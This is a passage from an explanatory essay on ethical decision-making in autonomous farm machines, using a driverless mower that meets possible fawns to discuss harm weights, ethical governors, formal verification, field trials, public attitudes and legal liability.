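That mistake has a small effect because the two best actions are almost equally good near a threshold. Making the slow pass instead of stopping adds only half a minute to the expected loss. An error at the low end is more serious. If the sensor reports 0.02 when the true figure is 0.3, the mower carries on, and the expected loss is 15 minutes instead of 4. A developer with limited time should probably improve the detection of fawns that the camera barely registers before trying to distinguish 0.3 from 0.45.

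The sensor can be wrong, and so can the assumption that a slow pass leaves 20% of the risk. If a slow pass leaves more than about 27%, stopping is better even at 0.3.

The third layer also needs numbers. When the probability that a fawn is there is 0.4, a person who knows no more than the mower adds nothing by choosing between the slow pass and stopping. But someone who could find out whether a fawn was there would be most useful at this probability, saving 3 minutes on average, not counting the time the check takes. At 0.3, a 23-second remote review by someone who never made mistakes would cut the expected loss from 4 minutes to about 1.8. If the mower carries on whenever the reviewer sees no fawn, remote review is worse than the slow pass once the reviewer misses more than about one fawn in six.

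### The ethical governor

An ethical governor is a separate software layer that checks each planned action against moral constraints and can block or change it. Ronald Arkin proposed one in 2008 to keep autonomous weapons within the laws of war. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes three options in Arkin's architecture: a governor that keeps unethical acts from being considered, a control that constrains the machine's plans, and an adaptor that turns an unethical action into an ethical one. On a mower, the governor might block it from continuing, and the adaptor might raise the cutter instead. According to Nallur, Arkin's proposal didn't specify how to judge whether an act was permissible and included no experiments. A later governor by Shim and Arkin was tested with users. It ran on a robot that helped carers of people with Parkinson's disease, and it intervened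 if, for example, the patient started yelling.

Alan Winfield and colleagues built a governor called a "consequence engine". *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes how it works. The robot simulates every available action and scores the outcome for each party: 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot may take any safe action. Otherwise it may take only the actions that are least dangerous for the human, even if that means bumping into them.

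Winfield's team tested this kind of governor on small wheeled robots, with other robots standing in for humans. When one "human" headed for a hole, the robot diverted it every time. When two did, the robot saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The results depended partly on noise and on which "human" moved first, so a governor with a sensible rule can still fail because the robot runs out of time.

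Governors of this kind judge single actions or short plans. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), which traces such work from Arkin to the present, proposes keeping a running total of how far a machine's behaviour has departed from what is acceptable. A mower could use something similar. Suppose it makes 40 slow passes at a reported probability of 0.3, which should kill 2.4 fawns on average, and a gamekeeper finds six carcasses. No single pass would look wrong, but the total would be a good reason to suspect the sensor.

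### A governor that reads task descriptions

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, present a recent version for robot arms. "Neuro-symbolic" means that it combines a neural network with explicit rules. The network is DistilBERT, a small language model, which they trained on everyday situations that people had labelled as morally acceptable or unacceptable. It reads a written description of the robot's task and outputs the probability that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

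risk = 0.6 × (probability of unsafe) + 0.2 × (1 − the larger of the two probabilities) + 0.2 × (variance of the two probabilities).

If the score is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe position.

There are only two categories, so the second and third terms, which are meant to account for the network's uncertainty, depend only on the same probability as the first. The score always rises with the probability of "unsafe", so a threshold on the score is equivalent to a threshold on that probability. The formula also leaves out how bad the harm would be, so a likely bruise can score higher than a less likely death.

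The researchers tested the governor on text and simulated task descriptions rather than on a physical arm. It classified 1,173 acceptable and 866 unacceptable cases correctly, raised 324 false alarms and missed 419 unacceptable cases. Its accuracy was about 73%, but it missed about a third of the unacceptable cases. During training, the network's error on familiar examples fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05, while its error on unfamiliar ones rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75. The researchers recognise this as overfitting, in which a network memorises its examples instead of learning general patterns.

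Even a much more accurate version would be of little use in the mowing case, because the description "mow the north meadow" is the same whether or not a fawn is lying there. The governor is intended to judge the purpose of a task and leave physical hazards to other safety systems, so on a farm it might catch an instruction to spray a stream, but not a mower approaching a fawn.

### What formal verification can prove

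Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system meets a written specification. Model checking, the method most often used for ethical governors, checks every possible execution of a system for one that breaks a stated property. Suppose a mower's decision layer receives four inputs: whether the object could be a person, which of three ranges the fawn probability falls into, whether the slope is steep, and whether there is a connection. These inputs have 24 combinations, and a model checker could confirm that the mower never carries on in any of the 12 where the object could be a person.

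Dennis and colleagues rebuilt Winfield's governor in a form they could check, on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. They proved that the robot always reached its target. They couldn't prove that no human ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human. But they did prove that a human didn't fall if the robot registered that the human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them. Even this result depended partly on the layout, because whenever both humans moved towards the hole at once, the hole happened to block the robot's path to the second one, so the robot never had to choose between them.

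The following year, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applied the approach to an unmanned aircraft. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains the procedure. A planner suggests several plans and labels each with the ethical principles it would violate. The program ranks the plans using a policy that specifies which violations are worse, then picks the least bad. Model checking confirmed that the program chose a plan that violated a principle only when every other plan was worse.

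Ranking the rules gives a layered design a way to choose when its fixed rules forbid every action. On the wet slope, a developer might rank "risk no person" first, "kill no animal" second and "leave standing crops alone" third, so the mower would slide into the crop. A calculation with a harm weight of 50 would send it toward the fawn instead, so the developer has to decide in advance which layer settles such cases.

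Nallur reports that checking four properties of the aircraft took four days. This may not matter much for a mower, because the manufacturer can do the check before the season, although a farmer who changed the rules in June would need a new one. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), one such checker examines the code that the machine will run, but does so off-line, so it doesn't slow the machine down.

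Verification can also reveal mistakes in a rule that everybody has approved. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that they programmed with the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as a means to a good one. They gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. When a fire broke out at night, people needed light to leave. The principle ruled out turning the lights on, because that was a slightly bad means to a good end, so the house didn't evacuate. A mower with the same principle could fail in the same way if its developer gave halting a value of −5 and a fawn's survival a value of 50. The mower couldn't stop for the fawn, because halting would be a bad means to a good end.

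Dennis and Fisher use the example to argue that approval from the people affected isn't enough, since many of them would have missed the problem. They also admit that it may not yet be possible to formally verify purely learned systems. That is a reason to learn a harm weight and put it into an explicit formula rather than train a network to choose the action directly.

Verification can't establish that the inputs are true. A proof about the mower's decisions remains valid even if the camera mistakes a child for bare ground.

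### Simulation and field trials

A simulation can include things that the 24 combinations leave out, such as braking distance, camera angles and two animals appearing at once. It is also an easy way to find programming errors. Nallur warns that in another robot with a consequence engine, a small error in the code that scores outcomes could reverse the robot's priorities. A few hundred simulated encounters would probably reveal such an error.

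But a simulation can't test its own assumptions. If the developer assumes that a slow pass reduces the risk to one fifth, the result will be about 2.4 dead fawns per season, however many seasons are simulated.

A field trial can test those assumptions. It should record at least missed animals, false stops and lost time. Missed animals are the hardest to count because the mower's log doesn't contain them. Somebody has to search the field independently, for example with a drone before mowing and on foot afterwards.

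Fawn deaths and lost time should be reported separately, because combining them requires a harm weight. Suppose one mower kills one fawn in a season and loses 150 minutes, while another kills three and loses 60. The first is better only if a fawn is worth more than 45 minutes. From a single score, a farmer or regulator who uses a different weight could not tell which mower is better.

Some of these trials are small enough to be practical, unlike those for risks to people, which need 600,000 cases. To check whether objects that the sensor rates at 0.3 have a probability below 0.4, a developer would need to identify about 80 of them, which is as many as the mower in the example encounters in two seasons. These objects should come from several farms and times of day.

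Measuring the remaining risk of the slow pass is harder. The developer would need about 140 slow passes over fawns to tell a risk of 20% from one of 27%, and about 28 fawns would die. Heated dummies would avoid these deaths, but a dummy doesn't shift or raise its head when a mower approaches. The developer could sensibly start with dummies, then run a small trial in which people search the field beforehand and remove the fawns they find.

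### Are moral dilemmas a fair test?

Researchers can also compare a machine's choices with human judgements, using a simple rule as a baseline. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix objects to such tests when they are based on moral dilemmas. He defines a benchmark as a dataset plus a measure of how well a program performs on it. Benchmarks work for image recognition because a picture of a dog has a correct label, but philosophers design dilemmas to have no agreed correct answer. They vary the details of a case until people's intuitions change, then ask which detail made the difference. The trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in a paper about abortion, can show at most that if people have certain intuitions, a certain principle explains them. LaCroix concludes that scoring a machine by its answer to a dilemma is a category mistake.

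The argument also applies to the aircraft work. LaCroix objects that choosing the "least unethical" plan assumes that somebody already knows which plan that is.

Someone who thinks there are no moral facts might reply that human agreement is the closest thing to a correct answer. LaCroix accepts this but thinks the problem is that researchers often mistake that agreement for ethics itself. Nallur defends dilemmas on more practical grounds, arguing that engineers need objective tests and will keep using dilemmas until somebody proposes an alternative. That explains the practice but doesn't justify it, since the only available test can still measure the wrong thing.

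Much of what matters can be tested without dilemmas. Dennis and Fisher accept that some cases have no agreed answer, and propose checking whether the program follows its stated principles and whether it gives the right answer in scenarios where people do agree, such as evacuating a burning house. Farms offer many such scenarios. People agree that a mower should stop for a child, and that it shouldn't become less cautious as the probability of a fawn rises. It also shouldn't take an action that is worse for both the fawn and the farmer than another available action. A consistency check would have flagged the decision tree for the mowing case, because its two cut-offs implied different values for the same fawn.

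These checks can't determine what the harm weight should be. A mower could be consistent and stop for every child while giving animals no weight at all. Dilemmas are useful here, as long as nobody treats them as a test with right answers. Showing farmers and neighbours what a weight of 50 implies on the wet slope lets them object before it happens. LaCroix doesn't rule out such uses if researchers know what they are measuring.

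### How many systems have been evaluated?

*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to build ethical decision-making into machines. Nearly half of the surveyed papers that use top-down methods contain no evaluation, perhaps because many of the proposals were never fully built. Most papers on bottom-up methods do contain one, usually a comparison with human judgements. Of the 15 papers in the survey's table of example evaluations, seven used experiments and four used formal methods, including one that used both.

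The field has no standard measure, and many researchers write their own criteria, so the results are hard to compare. Zhong and colleagues also found that some papers evaluate only computing speed, which does not show whether the choices were good.

None of the evaluations they describe involved farm machinery. The physical tests used small laboratory robots, and the rest used simulations, games or text. HAPPY HEDGEHOG, a robotic lawnmower, was closer to a farm machine, but it was tested only in a laboratory.

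Zhong and colleagues recommend that ethicists, computer scientists and experts in each domain develop principles and data for that domain. For mowing, a useful start would be a few hundred thermal recordings of fawns, young hares, nests and warm stones, made at different hours and in different heights of grass, each labelled by someone who walked over and checked what was there.

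## Should farm machines make moral decisions at all, and whose values should they follow?

Some philosophers object to building moral reasoning into machines at all. They oppose artificial moral agents, which Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins defined in 2019 as robots that reason about moral questions without real-time human input and go beyond matters of safety. If these philosophers are right, a mower needs good sensors and brakes but no harm weight. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, answer their objections point by point and defend such agents for some purposes.

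### Is a safe machine enough?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of a lift door that might close on someone, which needs a sensor rather than ethics. They also object to the common argument that robots will need ethics because they will work in places where they can hurt people. The same argument would apply to a toaster, which can burn someone, yet nobody thinks toasters need ethics. Critics of Winfield's experiments with the hole similarly argued that the robot needed to be more capable, because making it more ethical wouldn't have helped it save everyone.

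According to the abstract on The Living Library, Etzioni also concludes that there is little need to teach machines ethics, because cars have no moral agency and the kind of ethical choices people have made for millennia can deal with much of the problem. On a farm, someone could set a wind speed limit before the season, and the sprayer would stop when the wind reached it.

Li (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicles Without High Order Moral Algorithms*, distinguishes two kinds of algorithm. First-order algorithms handle tasks such as recognising traffic lights and giving way to pedestrians, and they let a car drive as safely, efficiently and comfortably as an expert would. Higher-order algorithms apply a theory such as utilitarianism to choose between harms, and Li thinks cars don't need them. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner can reach a patch of floor only by moving a bucket, which would spill the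 water. Li would give the robot a gentler grip rather than program it to weigh a clean floor against a wet one. Li also considers higher-order algorithms unworkable, partly because people disagree about who should write them and what they should contain.

Luo and Mei (2026) reply in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Function Without High-Order Moral Algorithms?* that recognising a traffic light is a legal requirement and involves no moral decision, so it can't replace a program that makes one. Better sensors can make accidents rarer, but brakes will still fail, and people and animals will still do unexpected things. A manufacturer who leaves such cases out of the program has also made a choice in advance. Li points out that human drivers react unpredictably in emergencies too. Luo and Mei accept this, but say it is understandable in people, who often have no time to think and who are held responsible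 for what they did.

Formosa and Ryan agree about the toaster but think that some machines need more than safety. They describe three situations where safety is not enough. A machine may let harm happen by doing nothing, like a robot that would never push you into a river but wouldn't pull you out either. It may have to decide whose safety comes first, as a robotic triage nurse would. Or safety may conflict with another value, for example when a patient refuses medicine.

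### Slow machines on private land

The objectors are mostly right about emergencies on a farm. A mower at 15 km/h can usually brake in a straight line, and improving its camera will save more lives than improving its moral theory. Formosa and Ryan would leave humans out of a car's decision mainly because there is no time to consult one. That reason is weak for a mower, which can stop and wait.

Repeated trade-offs are different, because better engineering reduces the time it takes to spare an animal but doesn't determine whether to accept the remaining delay. Suppose the mower in the running example had a perfect camera. It would ignore the 28 harmless objects, so stopping for all 12 fawns would take 60 minutes a season instead of 200. Because the camera would identify every fawn correctly, the earlier thresholds for p × H would apply to H alone. The mower would carry on if H were below 1.25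 minutes, make a slow pass if H were between 1.25 and 20, and stop if H were above 20. With an H of 15, it would make slow passes and kill 2.4 fawns a season on average, even though it had detected all 12.

Li's gentler grip works because it removes the conflict. A raised cutter would do the same if it left no risk and took no time. Until someone builds such a cutter, the mower needs a value for H, whether or not anyone states it.

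A farm machine can also let harm happen by doing nothing. A driverless tractor built only to be safe will drive past a sheep stuck on its back, even if its camera detects the animal. A rule to send the farmer a picture is easy to justify because sending one takes seconds, but a developer who thinks only about what the tractor might hit probably won't write it.

Etzioni's view fits these cases fairly well, since people can choose H and write the rule about sheep beforehand. But Formosa and Ryan count even a car that swerves towards the smaller group of pedestrians as a basic artificial moral agent, if its program treats that as the right thing to do. By that standard, a mower that multiplies a probability by a harm weight probably qualifies too. So the dispute is partly about what to call the mower, and both sides could accept a machine that applies values people have chosen.

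They still disagree about cases that nobody foresaw. Formosa and Ryan want a moral agent to adapt to new situations, but a slow machine can usually stop and ask instead. Their argument is strongest on the wet slope, where the machine can't do that, and on a public road, where stopping may be dangerous.

Another objection is that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan treat this as a reason to be careful about where and how often we use such machines, not as a reason never to build them. On a farm, the loss could undermine the stop-and-ask rule, because a contractor who has relied on a mower for ten years may no longer know where deer hide their young and may give a poor answer when the mower stops for guidance.

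### What Australians said

Two overlapping Australian studies asked members of the public about farm robots. For the first, Sassano, Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *You’re opening Pandora’s Box*, held 12 online dialogue groups between August and December 2023. The 67 participants came equally from city and farming regions, at least in the number of groups, and most had no direct connection to agriculture. In each 90-minute session, a facilitator presented imaginary fully automated fruit and poultry farms, then changed the details to find out why people held their views. At the end, participants answered poll questions, including these:

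| Is full automation justified? | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit and vegetables, as a business measure | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| Fruit and vegetables, for sustainability | 64% | 14% | 22% |
| Poultry, for biosecurity | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Poultry, for animal welfare | 33% | 35% | 32% |

Participants often used the same value to argue for opposite conclusions. Some thought robots would treat chickens better because robots don't lose their temper, while others expected automation to mean more crowded sheds. A developer therefore can't settle the matter by saying that a machine puts animal welfare first. Most participants, however, were suspicious of the companies behind the technology, and many disliked the idea of overseas operators making decisions about Australian farms.

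The second study, *A Step Too Far?* (Travers, Sparrow and colleagues, 2026), reanalysed the same dialogue groups and added two community juries from 2025, one with 12 members in Melbourne and one with 11 in Mildura, a farming centre. The jurors watched presentations by five experts, questioned them, and deliberated without a facilitator about when, if ever, full automation of farming would be acceptable.

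Participants in both formats largely rejected the idea that robots could take over responsibility for farm animals. When a facilitator suggested that a chicken might not care who looked after it, a Mildura juror replied that "we might care". Some jurors thought people owed animals a duty of care even during slaughter. Travers and colleagues conclude that Australians would probably reject ending all human contact with farm animals but might accept robots under human oversight.

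This evidence is useful but limited. The two studies share most of their participants, so they don't confirm each other independently. The organisers hadn't designed either format to study relations between people and animals, and most of the quotations on the subject come from the dialogue groups. Most of the jurors had an interest in agriculture. The animal scenario concerned chickens in sheds, and people may feel differently about wild fawns in a meadow.

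If these views carry over, they support keeping a person responsible for what the mower does, but they don't require that person to decide what to do each time the mower detects a warm stone. Nobody asked the participants about this, but most might be satisfied with someone who sets the harm weight, reads the season's log and walks the field after mowing.

### Who should set the values?

Li considers two ways to choose a machine's moral setting. Suppliers could sell different settings in a market, or they could carry out a public decision. Li objects that the market would select a setting only after real accidents, and that majority voting suits questions of welfare but not of life and property. The second objection is weaker on a farm, because a vote about fawns doesn't sacrifice any person.

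Luo and Mei want the government to set one standard, partly because personal settings create bad incentives. Their standard ranks four principles: equal rights to life, priority for people who obey traffic rules, least harm, and keeping to the original course. They claim that scholars are converging on mandatory settings, although Bracanović rejects them. They also cite a 2021 German law that puts human life above other interests and forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics. A tractor could follow all of this and still have no rule about fawns, because it can't apply "least harm" until someone decides how an animal's death compares with lost time.

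The table compares four candidates for making that decision. The entries are judgements, not survey results.

| Who decides | Knows most about | Gains from | May leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The field, the weather and the cost of delay | Finishing sooner | Workers, neighbours and wild animals |
| Manufacturer | What the sensors miss | Sales and lower liability | People who are affected but don't buy machines |
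| Regulator | Harm across many farms, if anyone reports it | Rules that are simple to enforce | Unusual farms and people without a lobby |
| Public | What people care about | Cheap food and more wildlife, mostly at the owner's expense | People whom the organisers don't invite |

Local knowledge is a good reason to give owners some control. *Legal framework for small autonomous agricultural robots* (Basu, Omotubora and colleagues, 2018) describes a designer who assumes that weeds grow mostly near walls and a farmer whose weeds are all in the middle of the field. The robot sprays badly even though it works as the designer intended. Mowers could likewise hit fawns in the middle of a field if the manufacturer programmed them to be careful only near the edges. However, knowing where the animals are doesn't make an owner impartial about how much the animals matter.

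Manufacturers have to be involved because they know the error rates, but Sassano and colleagues found a serious lack of trust in them. A manufacturer could also adjust a setting to help its sales. If customers complained about delays, it could lower H from 70 to 60. The mower in the running example would then pass the object slowly instead of stopping, and few customers would know that anyone had made a moral decision.

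Public consultation, like the surveys discussed earlier, can miss the people with the most at stake. Sassano and colleagues noticed that participants mentioned Pacific Island workers when discussing exploitation, but Australians when discussing the skilled jobs that robots might create. The researchers recommend including migrant farm workers in such discussions. For *Ethical aspects of AI robots for agri-food* (2022), van der Burg, Giesbers and colleagues interviewed 33 experts in the Netherlands, including farmers, developers, advisers and a safety officer, but no labourers. When the interviewer asked what a worker from Moldova would think of losing the job to a robot, an adviser answered that he would happily stay at home and look for another, though a Moldovan worker might have answered differently.

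Robohub's *Robot farmers could improve jobs and help fight climate change* (2021), an article by farm robotics researchers, calls for society as a whole to help set the direction of farming. This is reasonable, but someone still has to set the numbers a machine uses to make decisions, and experts would have to represent the animals' interests.

It seems best to divide the decision among the regulator, the manufacturer and the owner. After consulting the public, workers and animal experts, the regulator could set strict limits for risks to people, rules about spraying near neighbours, and a minimum harm weight for animals. The manufacturer would publish what its sensors miss and what each setting does. The owner could then choose a more protective setting but not a less protective one. In the mowing case, a minimum weight of 10 minutes would guarantee at least a slow pass, and if the owner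 chose 70, the mower would stop. A minimum of 3 minutes would be useless here, because the mower would still carry on.

Publishing the settings isn't enough to make them fair. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that a system should be judged by whether there is an acceptable ethical justification for how it distributes benefits and harms. They imagine a clear and otherwise fair program for allocating donated organs that slightly penalises patients who drive red sports cars. Understanding the program would make people trust it less. Similarly, a manufacturer might openly program its machines to give less weight to sparing fawns in fields without a public footpath, because fewer people would see the carcasses. That rule would be hard to defend even though anyone could understand it.

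### Who answers for harm?

Some philosophers argue that when an autonomous machine injures someone, there may be nobody to hold fully responsible. They call this a responsibility gap. The machine makes some decisions that its developer and owner couldn't fully control, so neither is fully responsible. The machine can't be responsible either if it has no consciousness or free will.

Formosa and Ryan reply that regulation can close the gap by making the manufacturer or the owner take full legal responsibility, as a dog's owner does for the dog without controlling its every move. They also mention a proposal by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin for compulsory insurance or a tax on all users of self-driving cars. If 1,000 mowers injured ten people in a season, as in the earlier fleet example, and compensation averaged €200,000, each mower's share would be €2,000. This would pay the victims, but it wouldn't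 punish a particular person, which some of them might also want.

The gap seems narrower for a mower with an explicit harm weight than for one with a neural network that chooses the action directly, because an investigator can find out who chose the weight. Li considers this a drawback, since whoever sets a moral algorithm would bear a kind of "original sin" for every accident that followed. Luo and Mei answer that driverless vehicles shift responsibility to the design stage with or without such an algorithm, and that a supplier who implements a publicly agreed standard didn't choose the standard's values. The second point is only partly convincing for farms, since a manufacturer who follows a public standard still chooses the camera and how thoroughly to test it.

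The law already has ways to assign responsibility. Basu and colleagues found no special regime for farm robots in the EU or the UK, so they assembled a framework from four existing kinds of law:

| Kind of law | Who acts | Farm example |
|---|---|---|
| Tort (civil wrongs) | The person who suffers the loss | A walker sues after a robot runs into her |
| Contract | A party to an agreement | A farmer claims against a supplier whose mower doesn't stop as promised |
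| Criminal | The state | Prosecutors charge a farm with breaking workplace safety law |
| Administrative | A public agency | An environmental agency fines a farm for not reporting a spill |

One accident can lead to several of these at once. In contract law, the parties can agree in advance how to share some of the liability. In administrative law, an agency can impose a penalty for breaking a rule even if nobody was harmed.

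Product liability belongs to tort. Under the EU directive that Basu and colleagues describe, which the UK adopted in its Consumer Protection Act 1987, liability for defective products is strict. The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its presentation, its likely uses and the time it went on sale. A warning in the manual that the camera can't detect people in tall maize therefore changes what the farmer can expect, but a passing walker won't have read it.

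The EU has since replaced that directive with Directive 2024/2853, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale when deciding whether it is defective. If technical complexity makes a defect or its role in the accident excessively hard to prove, the court must presume whichever of the two the claimant shows is likely. This should help an injured person who can't explain how a neural network failed to detect them. The UK's 1987 Act remains in force.

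Product liability does not cover much of the harm farm machines can do. Neither directive covers damage to property used only for business, so if a robot flattened a neighbour's barley, the neighbour would probably have to prove negligence. A wild fawn usually has no owner, so nobody can sue for its death. Protecting fawns requires criminal or administrative rules, such as a fine for switching off the animal detector, which an agency could impose before any animal is killed.

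Liability also affects how developers design the machines. A horticulture researcher told van der Burg and colleagues that developers often make robots less autonomous than they could be so that a human user is responsible for what happens. This casts some doubt on the stop-and-ask rule, because a manufacturer might have the mower ask the farmer either because the farmer knows more or to shift the blame to the farmer. It would be unfair to hold a farmer solely responsible for a restart approved from five unclear pictures. When the manufacturer's own reviewers approve the restart, or when a farmer hires the robot as a service, the company has a larger share of the decision and should bear more of the liability.

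Some interviewees suggested a "black box" recorder to help settle disputes. A mower's recorder should store the reported probability, the harm weight, the name of whoever set that weight, and the pictures a reviewer saw.

Harm that a developer intends is a separate problem. *Autonomous delivery robots* (Basu, Omotubora and Fox, 2024) proposes "robot self-defence" as a legal basis for robots that threaten pedestrians with small harms. A farm robot that always gives way to workers doesn't need that legal basis.

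### How a robot changes relations on the farm

Van der Burg and colleagues favour a relational approach, which considers how a robot changes relations between people, animals, businesses and machines. Their reason is that two mowers could make identical decisions and still have very different effects on a farm. They interviewed experts about robots that collect manure, weed, harvest, and sort or pack food. The experts talked about whether a robot could warn people, behave politely, take over heavy work and fit into a team, and rarely compared its intelligence with a person's.

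Their tolerance for mistakes, for example, depended on existing working relationships. An arable farmer accepted that a weeding robot would pull out some onions, because human weeders do too and nobody counts how many. People in food processing, where companies already monitor human errors, were less forgiving. A farmer who never counted dead fawns before buying a driverless mower might similarly accept the deaths it causes without asking whether they had increased.

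A relational approach also draws attention to harms that don't appear in a machine's log. Travers and colleagues note that farm animals that aren't used to people tend to fear them. If robots do the daily work, cattle may panic when a vet has to handle them, and both could get hurt, even if every decision the robots made was correct. A farmer who no longer sits in the cab may stop noticing which corner of the meadow the deer use, and a neighbour who used to wave down the driver may have nobody to talk to.

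Closer contact can also harm animals. A participant with farm experience told the Australian researchers that workers kick chickens that peck them, which a robot wouldn't do. So a farmer deciding what to automate should ask which kinds of contact help the animals and which harm them. Van der Burg and colleagues suggest that robots do monotonous and heavy jobs, while people do those that need craftsmanship, flexibility and creativity. On a mowing day, a person could search the grass at dawn before the robot cuts it.

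The approach can't replace a decision procedure, because it doesn't specify what a mower should do about an object with a 0.3 probability of being a fawn. Conflicts of interest can also go unnoticed if the wrong people describe the relations. Van der Burg and colleagues acknowledge that their experts said little about the balance of power, perhaps because they were already on the "power-side". Pickers might have said more, since they can lose their jobs to the robots and rarely have a say in whether a farm buys the machines.
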